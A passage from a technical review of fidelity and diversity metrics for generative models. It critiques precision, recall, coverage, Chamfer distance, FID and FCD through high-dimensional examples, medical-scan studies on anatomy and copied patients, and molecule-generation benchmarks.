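Their repair limits both the size of each ball and the contribution of each point. For clipped density they shorten any radius above the median to the median, and let $a_j$ be the number of these balls that contain the generated point $y_j$. For clipped coverage they keep the original radii, and let $b_i$ be the number of generated points in the ball around the reference point $x_i$. No point can contribute more than 1:

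$$\text{clipped density (raw)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min(a_j/k,\ 1)$$

$$\text{clipped coverage (raw)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(b_i/k,\ 1)$$

They then divide the raw clipped density by the value that the real data get against themselves, and cap the result at 1. For clipped coverage, they calculate how the raw score should fall as bad samples replace good ones, and rescale it so that a set with a fraction x of bad samples scores 1 − x.

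Both final scores fell in a straight line as images of pure noise replaced CIFAR-10 photographs, and no other coverage score tested did. A score of 0.4, roughly the best that any CIFAR-10 generator reached, therefore equals the score of a set with 40 per cent real photographs and 60 per cent noise. This makes scores easier to interpret, though the comparison is odd because the generated pictures mostly look fine. The best scores also rose with the size of the training set, from about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 to 1.0 on ImageNet, so a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing on every dataset.

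Clipping doesn't help with the pentagons, because all the balls have the same radius and none of them is shortened. Each generated point's count of 2 becomes 1 and each reference ball holds two generated points, so both clipped scores are 1.

### Dependence on k

Vashist and colleagues scored 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a one-step generator, against 10,000 ImageNet photographs using Inception features and different values of k. The last column below gives the coverage the formula predicts for a perfect generator.

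| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision for the same images rises from 0.52 at k = 1 to 0.78 at k = 3. Vashist and colleagues criticise coverage for the same sensitivity to k, but the rise in coverage is predictable, and the last two columns agree at every k. Coverage gives no sign that iMF-XL/2 falls short of a perfect generator in this feature space, and the model's density is slightly above 1. However, its recall of 0.44 at k = 1 suggests a loss of variety, since real photographs scored about 0.5 on a similar test.

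### Points inside and outside a sphere

The generated point at the centre of the pentagon is a small example of a problem that grows with the number of dimensions. In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) put the real data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and the generated data on a second sphere with the same centre. The surfaces touch only when their radii are equal, so precision and recall should both be near 0 except when the radii are close. This holds in two dimensions, but in many dimensions precision is near 1 when the generated sphere is smaller and near 0 when it is larger, and recall does the opposite.

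This happens because independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two random points on the unit sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart. Even among 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, a typical point is about 1.3 from its nearest neighbour, which sets the radius of its ball. A generated point on a sphere of radius 0.5 is about √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 from a typical reference point, so it falls inside nearly every ball. A generated point on a sphere of radius 1.2 is about 1.47 from its nearest reference point, so it falls inside none. The smaller sphere gets a precision of 1 and the larger gets 0, although the smaller is the worse imitation, with its surface 0.5 from the real one rather than 0.2.

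Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved this for spheres as the number of dimensions grows, provided the number of samples doesn't grow exponentially with the dimension. They also found the asymmetry in photographs of faces and in CIFAR-10 by changing the contrast of real images. Images at 0.4 times the normal contrast had higher precision than images at normal contrast.

Their remedy uses the fact that the asymmetry reverses when the balls surround the other set. They define a complementary precision, with balls around the generated points:

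$$\text{cPrecision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(y_j)\text{ for some } i\right]$$

Symmetric precision is the smaller of precision and cPrecision, and symmetric recall is the smaller of recall and its complement, coverage. Both scores are near 0 for a sphere that is too small or too large, but they are still 1 for the two pentagons.

The complementary score depends heavily on the number of samples. Vashist and colleagues used real ImageNet photographs as the generated set, with 10,000 other photographs as the reference and k = 1. Symmetric precision was 0.50 with 10,000 photographs in the generated set, 0.25 with 30,000 and 0.17 with 50,000. The coverage formula with the two sets exchanged, N/(M + N − 1), predicts these values, where N is the number of reference photographs and M the number in the generated set. Adding generated points shrinks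 the balls around them, so a smaller fraction of the balls contain a reference point.

### Hub points

In high-dimensional spaces, some points are also near neighbours of a great many others, while many points are neighbours of none. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, call this hubness and attribute many failures of distance-based scores to it. A generated hub falls inside the balls around many real points and raises coverage, even if it doesn't look much like the images it covers.

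By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points drawn from a high-dimensional bell curve around the origin is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the origin. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to every other point. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs. Collecting more data doesn't help either. The underlying cause is uneven density, since hubness disappears for points spread evenly over a sphere.

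Salvy and colleagues correct the distances before computing any score. For each real point, let $\mu_i$ be the average distance to its K nearest real neighbours, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of all the $\mu_i$. They replace each distance between real points by

$$\frac{d(x_i, x_j)}{\sqrt{(\mu_i/\bar\mu)\,(\mu_j/\bar\mu)}}$$

and repeat this ten times. Points in crowded regions have a small $\mu_i$, so their distances grow, until all points have nearly the same average distance to their neighbours. A generated point gets its own scaling factor, computed only from its distances to real points.

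On its own, this step would pull bad samples closer to the real data. The method therefore compares each generated point's factor with those of its real neighbours, and rejects the point if the difference is larger than it is for 95 per cent of real points. It does this check at two values of K. A perfect generator should lose about 5 per cent of its samples at each check, which seems acceptable.

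In a set of generated bedrooms, the worst hub fell in 64 real neighbourhoods before the correction and 4 after it. With DINOv3 features, the correction also raised the correlation between clipped density and the rate at which people failed to tell generated images from real ones, from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet.

Another of Salvy and colleagues' results is harder to interpret. Guidance raised the clipped coverage of DiT-XL/2 from 0.64 to 0.83 before the correction, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 afterwards. They count the drop as a success because guidance should reduce variety, but Backour and colleagues found slightly higher recall with guidance on another model, also in DINOv2 features. The test therefore assumes that guidance reduces variety, which the scores are supposed to establish.

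### Sanity checks with known answers

Each of these repairs was tested on the fault it was meant to fix. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of scores through the same set of checks and concluded that every current fidelity and diversity score is flawed. Three of these pairs have not been described yet. α-precision and β-recall use a single large ball in a space produced by a trained network. Precision cover and recall cover count a ball only if it contains several points. Probabilistic precision and recall give all balls the same radius and give more weight to points near a ball's centre.

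Räisä and colleagues used artificial data, for which they knew the right answer, and a program to apply the pass criteria. In one check, the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the generated data follow an identical curve whose centre moves from one side of 0 to the other. Each set has 1,000 points, and the scores are averages over ten runs. To pass on "purpose", a score must be at least 0.2 higher where the curves coincide than at either end, with no large detours on the way up or down. To pass on "bounds", it must be within 0.05 of 1 where they coincide and within 0.05 of 0 at both ends. A score has to do this in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

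Other checks add an outlier, drop or invent modes, stretch one axis, surround a sphere with a ring, or vary the sample size. There are 30 criteria in all. Adding up the published passes for each score gives these totals.

| Pair | Passes for the fidelity score (of 30) | Passes for the diversity score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density, coverage | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision, β-recall | 11 | 9 |
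| Precision cover, recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision, symmetric recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision, probabilistic recall | 13 | 10 |

All twelve scores failed the same few checks. One of these compares two sets of points that differ by six standard deviations in one dimension and not at all in up to 1,000 others. A plot of that one dimension would show two separate humps. But in 1,001 dimensions, two random points from the same set are about 44.7 apart, and two from different sets are about 45.1 apart, so scores based on Euclidean distance barely change.

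In another check, the real and generated points fill two cubes that share 20 per cent of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. In 64 dimensions, the cubes overlap along 97.5 per cent of every edge, and no score came close to 0.2. A rule that checks whether every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 would give the right answer, since 20 per cent of the generated points pass it on average.

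The check that compares whole numbers with unrounded ones is similar. Every score failed it, mostly where the rounding was very fine, but a test for whole numbers would pass it easily. Although these cases are artificial, they support using explicit rules alongside distance scores in domains that have such rules.

Räisä and colleagues also reply to three objections. They answer the complaint that toy data are unrealistic by arguing that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. Some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed, but they say every score failed so many that removing a few would not make it acceptable. They agree that an imperfect score can be useful, but say its users need to know which faults are present in their own data.

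The reply to the second objection is less convincing for the bounds criteria. Precision between two samples from the same distribution is well below 1 by construction, so it fails many of these criteria for the same reason. An evaluator can correct for this by scoring real data as a baseline. Failures on the purpose criteria are more serious, because a baseline can't correct a score that moves in the wrong direction.

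Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of the scores for absolute judgments, such as whether a model is good enough to release. To compare models, they recommend choosing scores according to which faults matter, for example avoiding precision, recall and symmetric precision where outliers are likely. Later work has made some progress. Salvy and colleagues ran the same benchmark on clipped density and clipped coverage, which each passed 18 of the 30 criteria. With the hubness correction, they passed 23 and 22 respectively.

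### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues propose dropping the balls altogether and averaging the distance from each point to the nearest point of the other set. Engineers use the same idea, under the name Chamfer distance, to compare three-dimensional shapes. With k = 1 the two scores are

$$\text{Chamfer-fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert, \qquad \text{Chamfer-coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert$$

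and with a larger k each minimum becomes the average distance to the k nearest points. Lower is better for both. They change more gradually with k than precision does, although Chamfer-fidelity for the iMF-XL/2 images still rose from 10.50 at k = 1 to 15.12 at k = 100.

For the two pentagons, both Chamfer distances are 0.618. Vashist and colleagues point out that a value above 0 correctly shows that the sets differ. But two separate samples from one distribution also have a Chamfer distance above 0. When they compared 10,000 real photographs with 10,000 others, the two distances were 10.59 and 10.57. Chamfer distance, like precision, should therefore be compared with a baseline from real data. In Inception features, the iMF-XL/2 images have distances of 10.50 and 10.65, within 1 per cent of that baseline.

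Their noise test is meant to show that scores based on balls ignore visible damage. They took 5,000 images from LAION, a large collection of web images, compressed each with Stable Diffusion's encoder, added random noise to the compressed version and turned it back into a picture. The originals were the reference data. As the noise grew, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and density fell from 1.21 to 1.18, while Chamfer-fidelity rose from 31.38 to 34.96.

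The set-up favours this result. Every damaged picture has its own original in the reference set, at the centre of a ball, and counts as realistic until the noise moves it farther from the original than the original's third-nearest neighbour. Real evaluations don't pair images like this. Fresh real photographs have a precision of about 0.75 at k = 3, so a score of 1.00 would suggest copying. In a repeat with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, Chamfer-fidelity rose by 20 per cent and density fell by 18 per cent, from 1.13 to 0.93, although Vashist and colleagues describe the ball-based scores, which include density, as nearly unchanged.

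Sample size is a better argument for Chamfer distance. A larger set of real photographs should cover a fixed reference set more closely. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 improved Chamfer-coverage from 10.57 to 9.56, while recall went from 0.52 to 0.50. (FID fell from 4.13 to 0.85 on the same sets.)

They also altered the mix of 50,000 real photographs and compared the result with 10,000 reference photographs, at k = 3. Every photograph was real, so only the diversity scores should get worse.

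| 50,000 real photographs | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-fidelity | Chamfer-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.757 | 0.711 | 11.21 | 10.09 |
| 90 per cent from 100 classes | 26.64 | 0.768 | 0.740 | 11.23 | 11.14 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies each | 3.47 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 11.26 | 10.53 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.752 | 0.362 | 11.15 | 12.99 |

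Recall improved slightly when 100 classes made up most of the set, because the other 900 were still present. It fell to 0 for the copies because each image's three nearest neighbours were copies of itself, at distance 0, so every ball had radius 0. Chamfer-coverage worsened by sensible amounts in all three cases, while Chamfer-fidelity barely changed. FID also worsened in all three, much more sharply.

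Chamfer distance can also mislead. A generator that copied the reference images would have a Chamfer-fidelity of 0, far better than new photographs would. In the example with nine numbers, the stray point 5 improves Chamfer-coverage from 3.84 to 2.44 because it is the generated point closest to the missing group at 10 and 11.

The spheres are also a problem, because both Chamfer distances are lower for the half-size sphere than for a perfect generator. With 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, new samples from the real sphere are about 1.3 from their nearest reference point, while points on the half-size sphere are about 1.06 away. Real image features are not spread over spheres like this, but the example shows that leaving out the balls doesn't remove the asymmetry.

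### Where the scores disagree about real generators

Vashist and colleagues scored many ImageNet generators, using 100,000 images from each and the settings its developers released. All the scores below except FID use DINOv2 features and k = 1. The Chamfer values are multiplied by 100 and can't be compared with those above.

| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-fidelity | Chamfer-coverage |
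|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 81.82 | 70.67 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.50 | 59.99 |
| iMF-XL/2, 1 step | 1.48 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| Drifting-L, 1 step | 1.24 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| Priming-L, 1 step | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 60.66 | 54.09 |

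Drifting-L is the strongest evidence against FID. It has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 but does worse on the other four scores and on the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features (213 against 139). StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs but differ widely on everything else. Precision looks unreliable for BigGAN, whose precision is higher than StyleGAN-XL's and almost equal to Drifting-L's.

Vashist and colleagues also conclude that one-step generators still trail DiT-XL/2, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Priming-L scores better than DiT-XL/2 on FID, recall and the DINOv2 Fréchet distance, but worse on precision and both Chamfer distances. The gap in Chamfer-coverage is only 0.3 per cent, which is larger than the variation between repeated runs, but nobody has shown that a person would notice it.

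The same doubt applies to Vashist and colleagues' claim that recall wrongly ranks one-step IMM above DiT-XL/2. They base this on IMM being worse on every other score, including their own Chamfer-coverage. But they judge rival scores largely by their agreement with Chamfer distance, which is not an independent ground truth.

The paper does offer some outside support. Both Chamfer distances improve steadily as IMM takes more steps, as one would expect, and generated images far from any real photograph look worse on inspection. But for all four models, the farthest images show cluttered scenes, and cluttered real photographs are also far from their neighbours. The paper includes no human ratings, which would be the obvious way to settle the disputed cases.

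The benchmark also allows a fairer test of precision and recall on generators trained to minimise FID, because it measures them with DINOv2, which the Inception-only training did not use. For JiT-H, that training cut FID from 1.65 to 0.39, but precision fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and recall from 0.40 to 0.33, and both Chamfer distances got worse. In Yang and colleagues' results, the same kind of training had moved Inception-based precision and recall closer to those of real photographs. For pMF-H, the Inception-only training improved FID, precision, recall and both Chamfer distances.

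## Synthetic medical images with wrong anatomy

Real medical scans are hard to obtain because privacy rules limit sharing, experts need a long time to label them, and rare diseases produce few scans. Researchers therefore generate artificial scans, often to train other software. A generated scan can look convincing and still contain a structure that no body has. For overlapping cubes and whole numbers, an explicit rule would find the fault that every distance-based score missed, but nobody can write a short rule that separates possible brains from impossible ones.

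Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that matter*, tested how well the usual scores work without such a rule. They damaged real brain scans in known ways and compared these scores with how well a segmentation model performed on the same scans. A segmentation model marks a structure, such as a tumour or a blood vessel, pixel by pixel.

### Damaging real brain scans

The usual measure of segmentation is the Dice coefficient, which compares two sets of marked pixels, A and B:

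$$\mathrm{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice coefficient is 1 if two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If a doctor marks 100 pixels as tumour, a model marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both sets, the Dice coefficient is (2 × 60) / (100 + 80), or 0.67.

A generated scan has no correct segmentation to compare with, so Deo and colleagues ran a pretrained segmentation model on every image and used a second method, EvanySeg, to estimate the Dice coefficient of the result. On undamaged scans, the estimate was 0.907 in most experiments and 0.948 in the tumour experiments.

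The image scores included FID and several related distances, precision, recall, density, coverage, the Inception Score, and two measures of perceptual difference. They also included the Vendi Score, which measures variety within one set, and AuthPct, which estimates the share of images that are not near-copies of training data.

Some changes damaged the whole image, such as three kinds of random noise, including the Rician noise typical of MRI scanners. Others affected only the tumour, blurring its edge or adding a brightness gradient inside it. A third group changed the mix of images. For example, Deo and colleagues varied the share from each of two scanners, added copies of training images, and removed a rare anatomical type of an artery at the base of the brain.

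| Change (strongest version) | Estimated Dice before and after | FID and related distances |
|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | 0.907 → 0.451 | much worse |
| Gaussian noise | 0.907 → 0.799 | much worse |
| Blurred tumour edge | 0.948 → 0.845 | almost unchanged |
| Brightness gradient in the tumour | 0.948 → 0.881 | almost unchanged |
| 45 per cent copies of training images | 0.907 → 0.909 | better |
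| Rare artery type removed | 0.907 → 0.904 | better |
| Implausible contrast between grey and white matter | 0.907 → 0.908 | worse |

Deo and colleagues found that blurring the tumour's edge lowered the estimated Dice by 11 per cent but hardly changed precision, recall or the perceptual measures. Among the other measures, only the CT score, which tests for copied data, showed even a slight response.

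However, their chart of this result is weak evidence. In most rows, the CT score has a standardised value of about 4.24 and the other eighteen values are about −0.24. Standardising any row of nineteen values gives these numbers when one value is far larger than the rest, so a modest change in FID would be invisible on that scale. Other experiments do support the conclusion that whole-image scores are poor at detecting damage to a tumour.

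The segmentation score is computed for one image at a time, so it can't detect copies or a missing type of artery. The image also isn't compared with the anatomy it was supposed to show, so a generated vessel with crisp edges in the wrong place could presumably get a high score.

Deo and colleagues also scored the output of trained generators. On blood vessels, the estimated Dice was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for a variational autoencoder and 0.67 for a GAN, but several of the distances ranked the GAN above the autoencoder. Precision, recall, density and coverage were generally near zero for every generator, so they were hardly any use for ranking. On tumours, the estimates were 0.78 for the diffusion model and 0.56 for the GAN. Five generators are too few to show how strongly FID and segmentation quality are related, but these results show that choosing by FID can pick the wrong model.

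### Copied patients

Copying is a bigger problem in medicine than in most fields, because a generator that reproduces a training scan may expose a patient's data. In the brain study, AuthPct correctly fell sharply as the share of copies rose, while FID improved.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, measured the same effect by replacing part of a diffusion model's output with real brain scans plus a little noise. When these copies made up half the set, a feature distance between generated and real scans fell from 0.073 to 0.017 and coverage rose from 0.384 to 0.982, so both measures appeared to improve. The share of generated scans unusually close to a real one rose from 1 to 51 per cent, very near the true share of copies. But 48 per cent of new real scans from other patients are also this close to a real one, so a high value doesn't prove copying.

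*The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test on lung CT scans and chest X-rays, with 233 settings, each a type of fault at a given severity. No score detected every fault, and none reliably detected copies, although a network built to detect copies found exact ones. Switching to another feature network changed whether a score detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be for the score to detect it, in 38 per cent of the CT comparisons and 61 per cent of the X-ray comparisons.

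Seyfarth and colleagues then trained 27 CT generators that work on compressed scans. The copy detector flagged 625 of 800 scans from the generator with the lowest FID, and 374 from the generator whose compression step lost the least detail. The detector probably flags too many, because its threshold was set by comparing each training scan with only 39 validation scans, whereas a generated scan could resemble any of 800 training scans. The threshold was the same for both generators, though, and choosing by FID would have favoured the one with more flagged scans.

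The two studies disagree about how well recall detects missing patient types. Deo and colleagues found recall informative when they removed the rare artery type. In the CT and X-ray tests, recall and coverage responded more clearly to repeated images than to missing patient types, which were hard to detect with any score.

Nishankar and colleagues also found that recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 as they removed 80 per cent of the generated scans at random, because the balls around the remaining scans grew. They call this mode dropping, but random removal does not target any particular kind of scan, so the experiment mainly shows that recall depends on sample size.

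### Why a faulty tumour barely moves FID

FID's features describe the whole image, because Inception's last pooling layer averages each feature over an 8 by 8 grid of positions. If a badly drawn tumour changes a feature by δ at only one of the 64 positions, the average changes by δ/64. FID squares the difference between the means, so even if every generated scan had the same fault, this feature would add only δ²/4096 to the first term of the formula. A fault that changed the feature by δ at all 64 positions would add δ². The difference is less extreme in real networks, because each position responds to a large part of the image and these parts overlap, but a local fault still tends to add less than a widespread one.

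Medical scans can lose detail before a network computes any features from them. Seyfarth and colleagues shrank CT volumes of 512 × 512 × 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to 112 × 112 × 112 for their main feature network. That leaves about one voxel for every 48, and a spot four voxels wide in the original becomes less than one voxel wide. A radiologist looking for small nodules would work with the full-resolution scan.

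Training the feature network on medical images may help, but only up to a point. Nishankar and colleagues added noise either inside a tumour or inside a healthy region of the same shape and size, and compared how much each changed the feature distance. At the stronger noise levels, noise in the tumour changed the distance 1.03 to 1.10 times as much as noise in the healthy region with Inception features, and 1.4 to 1.8 times as much with a network trained on radiology images. At weaker noise levels, however, the radiology network's distance was zero for both regions, while the Inception distance still changed.

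Another option is to score only the relevant region of the image. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) describes generators that draw a new tumour into a real kidney scan and leave the rest unchanged. FID on whole scans would mostly compare real anatomy with itself, so the researchers computed it on crops around the tumour. FID still didn't rank the generators by how useful their images were for training segmentation models. A generator that worked on single slices had about the same FID as one that also used neighbouring slices, but its images were much less useful. A fully three-dimensional generator had the worst FID, but its images were about as useful as those from the generator that used neighbouring slices.

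### Measuring anatomy without a simple rule

Many medical image generators start from a mask that labels each pixel as part of an organ, a tumour or the background. Because the mask specifies the intended anatomy, an evaluator can run a segmentation model on the generated image and use the Dice coefficient to measure how much the result overlaps with the mask. *seg2med* (2025), which generates synthetic CT and MR scans, uses a similar test that measures the Dice overlap between organs in the synthetic and target images.

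A small shift in position lowers the Dice coefficient more for a small structure than for a large one. If a generator draws a tumour of 10 × 10 pixels three pixels too far to the right, 70 pixels overlap and the coefficient is 0.70. The same shift in an organ of 100 × 100 pixels gives 0.97. The coefficient can also stay high when the generator invents a finding. If the generator draws a 100-pixel tumour perfectly and adds a second one of 20 pixels, the coefficient is 200/220, or 0.91, though a doctor would probably consider the second tumour a serious error. Counting separate tumours would catch it.

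When there is no mask, evaluators can compare organ measurements between real and generated scans. Seyfarth and colleagues used software to outline the lungs, heart and aorta in 49 real scans and 100 scans from each generator, then compared the distributions of organ volumes. FID barely predicted whether organs had realistic sizes. Across the 27 generators, a straight-line fit on FID accounted for between 0.1 and 11.9 per cent of the variation in volume errors, depending on the organ.

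The volume comparison leaves out every organ that the software failed to outline. The worst anatomy is probably the most likely to cause such a failure, so studies should report the failure rate with the volumes. The comparison also cannot detect an organ that has the right volume but the wrong shape.

Simple measurements can still add a lot to FID. When Seyfarth and colleagues changed the brightness of real CT scans, FID alone accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in how severe the change was. Adding the average density of the left lung raised that to 90 per cent. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it is a best case.

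Expert readers can judge anatomy directly, but they are slow and can miss a lack of variety. Nishankar and colleagues found their diffusion model's brain scans difficult to distinguish from real ones by eye, but the generated scans' coverage was 0.384, compared with 0.970 for real scans of other patients.

Expert opinion is also a useful check on automated scores. Nishankar and colleagues cite a study by Woodland and colleagues of sixteen generators, in which Fréchet distances agreed with experts better when computed with networks trained on everyday photographs than with networks trained on radiology images. The tumour-noise experiment might lead one to expect the opposite, so this result suggests that nobody should assume a medical network is better without testing it.

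### Usefulness for training

If synthetic scans are meant to train other software, an evaluator can train the software on them and test it on scans of real patients. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, call this the gold standard for biomedical images and describe cases in retinal imaging where the results conflict with FID and its variants.

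Folguera-Profitós (2026) systematically reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Of these, 101 used automated image scores and 50 used human readers. Training segmentation models only on synthetic images lowered the Dice coefficient by a median of 10.2 per cent compared with training on real ones. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised it by a median of 1.2 per cent. Classification models gained more, with a median improvement of 4.3 per cent in accuracy.

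These medians combine very different studies, and only 60 of the 160 had a low overall risk of bias. About three quarters of the studies used GANs, so the loss of 10.2 per cent may be smaller for recent diffusion models. The loss also doesn't show what is wrong with the synthetic images. A segmentation model could do worse because the synthetic tumours have the wrong shape, all look alike or don't match their masks. Usefulness for training therefore has the same limitation as other single scores, although it measures something people want.

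### A Fréchet loss for medical generators

*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (July 2026) applies the training method of Yang and colleagues to models that generate a scan from a mask. The researchers tested the method on two collections of liver CT scans (LiTS and MCT-LTDiag) and one of brain tumour MRI scans (BraTS). They then trained segmentation models with the generated images and tested them on real scans from held-out patients. The table gives Dice coefficients in per cent.

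| Additions to the real training scans | LiTS liver | LiTS tumour | MCT-LTDiag tumour | BraTS dead tumour core | BraTS active tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 14.5 | 45.9 | 36.3 | 61.4 |
| Rotated, scaled and similarly altered scans | 85.9 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 47.6 | 68.2 |
| Images from the original generator | 86.6 | 46.9 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| Images after Fréchet training on Inception features | 83.5 | 44.5 | 55.8 | 42.9 | 65.3 |
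| Images after Fréchet training on biomedical features | 87.8 | 52.3 | 64.5 | 47.4 | 66.9 |

Training on Inception features, which amounts to minimising FID, made the images less useful than those of the original generator in four of the five columns. Training on features from a biomedical network made them more useful in all five, with the largest gain for liver tumours. For brain tumours, altering real scans gave slightly higher Dice coefficients than the Fréchet-trained generator, which did better on the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces. The researchers appear to have chosen the biomedical network for each collection using the reported test scores, which would make that row look somewhat better than it should.

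Improvements in Fréchet distance poorly predicted gains in Dice. One Fréchet distance, computed from hand-defined measures of brightness and texture, fell by 62 per cent on LiTS, 94 per cent on MCT-LTDiag and 90 per cent on BraTS. Compared with the original generator, Dice rose by 5.4 points for LiTS tumours, 3.6 for MCT-LTDiag tumours, and 1.0 and 1.9 for the two brain tumour regions in BraTS. The collection with the smallest fall in distance had the largest gain in Dice, though three collections are too few to establish a trend.

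The study did not measure the anatomy of the generated scans separately. It reports distances between sets of images and the performance of the trained segmentation models, and judges the shapes of generated tumours only from example pictures. The study suggests that more faithful tumours explain the gains, which is plausible but untested. Every generated scan came from a mask, so the study could have tested this by running a segmentation model trained on real scans on the generated ones and computing the Dice coefficient between its output and those masks, before and after the Fréchet training.

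## Valid molecules that are near copies or far from the data

Unlike anatomy, molecules follow a short rule that a program can check: atoms of each element form only certain numbers of bonds. Many generators now pass this check almost every time, so it rarely distinguishes good generators from bad ones. Widely used versions of the check have also contained mistakes.

A program can store a molecule as a graph, which is a list of atoms and the bonds between them, or as a string. In SMILES, the usual string notation, letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks where a ring closes. Ethanol is CCO and benzene is C1=CC=CC=C1. Both forms usually leave out hydrogen atoms, which the software adds to give the other atoms their usual number of bonds.

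An atom's valence is the sum of its bonds, with a double bond counting as two and a triple bond as three. It is 4 for neutral carbon, 3 for neutral nitrogen and 2 for neutral oxygen. The checking program, usually the open-source package RDKit, reads the string and adds up the bonds at each atom. It accepts CC(C)(C)C, where the second carbon has four neighbours, and rejects CC(C)(C)(C)C, where the second carbon has five.

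One misplaced character can make a SMILES string invalid, as Flam-Shepherd, Zhu and Aspuru-Guzik (2021) point out in *Keeping it Simple*. Some designers prevent this by using SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a valid molecule, or graph generators that never give an atom more bonds than it can form. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, a widely used benchmark, reports 100 per cent validity for two generators with such constraints and 7.6 per cent for a simple model that predicts characters from very little context. Because the constraints guarantee a perfect score, it does not measure what the generators learned from the data.

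### The GuacaMol benchmark

Brown and colleagues built the GuacaMol benchmark in 2018 around ChEMBL, a database of molecules that chemists have made and tested. The benchmark measures validity, uniqueness and novelty, and has two scores that compare the generated molecules with the reference data.

The first is the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD). It uses the same formula as FID, with the same means and covariances, but the features come from ChemNet, a network trained to predict the biological activity of molecules, instead of Inception. GuacaMol turns the distance into a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better:

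$$S = \exp(-0.2 \cdot \mathrm{FCD})$$

*SmileyLlama*, a paper on adapting a language model to chemistry, warns that converting FCD to a score squeezes large distances together. A score of 0.913 corresponds to an FCD of about 0.46 and a score of 0.015 to about 21, while any FCD above 38 gives a score that rounds to 0.000.

The second compares simple properties, such as molecular weight and the number of rings. For each property, Brown and colleagues compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the real and generated distributions,

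$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

and average $\exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ over the properties. They compared five trained or search-based generators with their dummy model, which returns random training molecules.

| Score (higher is better) | Random training molecules | SMILES LSTM | VAE | AAE | ORGAN | Graph MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 0.822 | 0.379 | 1.000 |
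| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.687 | 0.994 |
| KL score | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| FCD score | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.015 |

The SMILES LSTM network generates strings one character at a time. Graph MCTS starts from a single molecule and searches a tree of possible changes to its graph. VAE and AAE are autoencoders, and ORGAN is a GAN that generates strings.

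Although Graph MCTS matches or beats SMILES LSTM on each of the first three scores, its FCD score is 0.015, compared with 0.913 for the LSTM. About 4% of the LSTM's strings are invalid, but a chemist can discard those automatically. There is no equally easy way to make Graph MCTS's molecules resemble those in ChEMBL.

Brown and colleagues also had SMILES LSTM, Graph MCTS and two other methods design molecules for specific goals, then checked the best 100 from each task against lists of unstable or otherwise unwanted fragments. The pass rate was 77 per cent for SMILES LSTM, the same as for the best molecules picked from ChEMBL, and 22 per cent for Graph MCTS. Brown and colleagues caution that the lists are incomplete and controversial, so passing doesn't make a molecule good.

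### High validity, uniqueness and novelty far from the data

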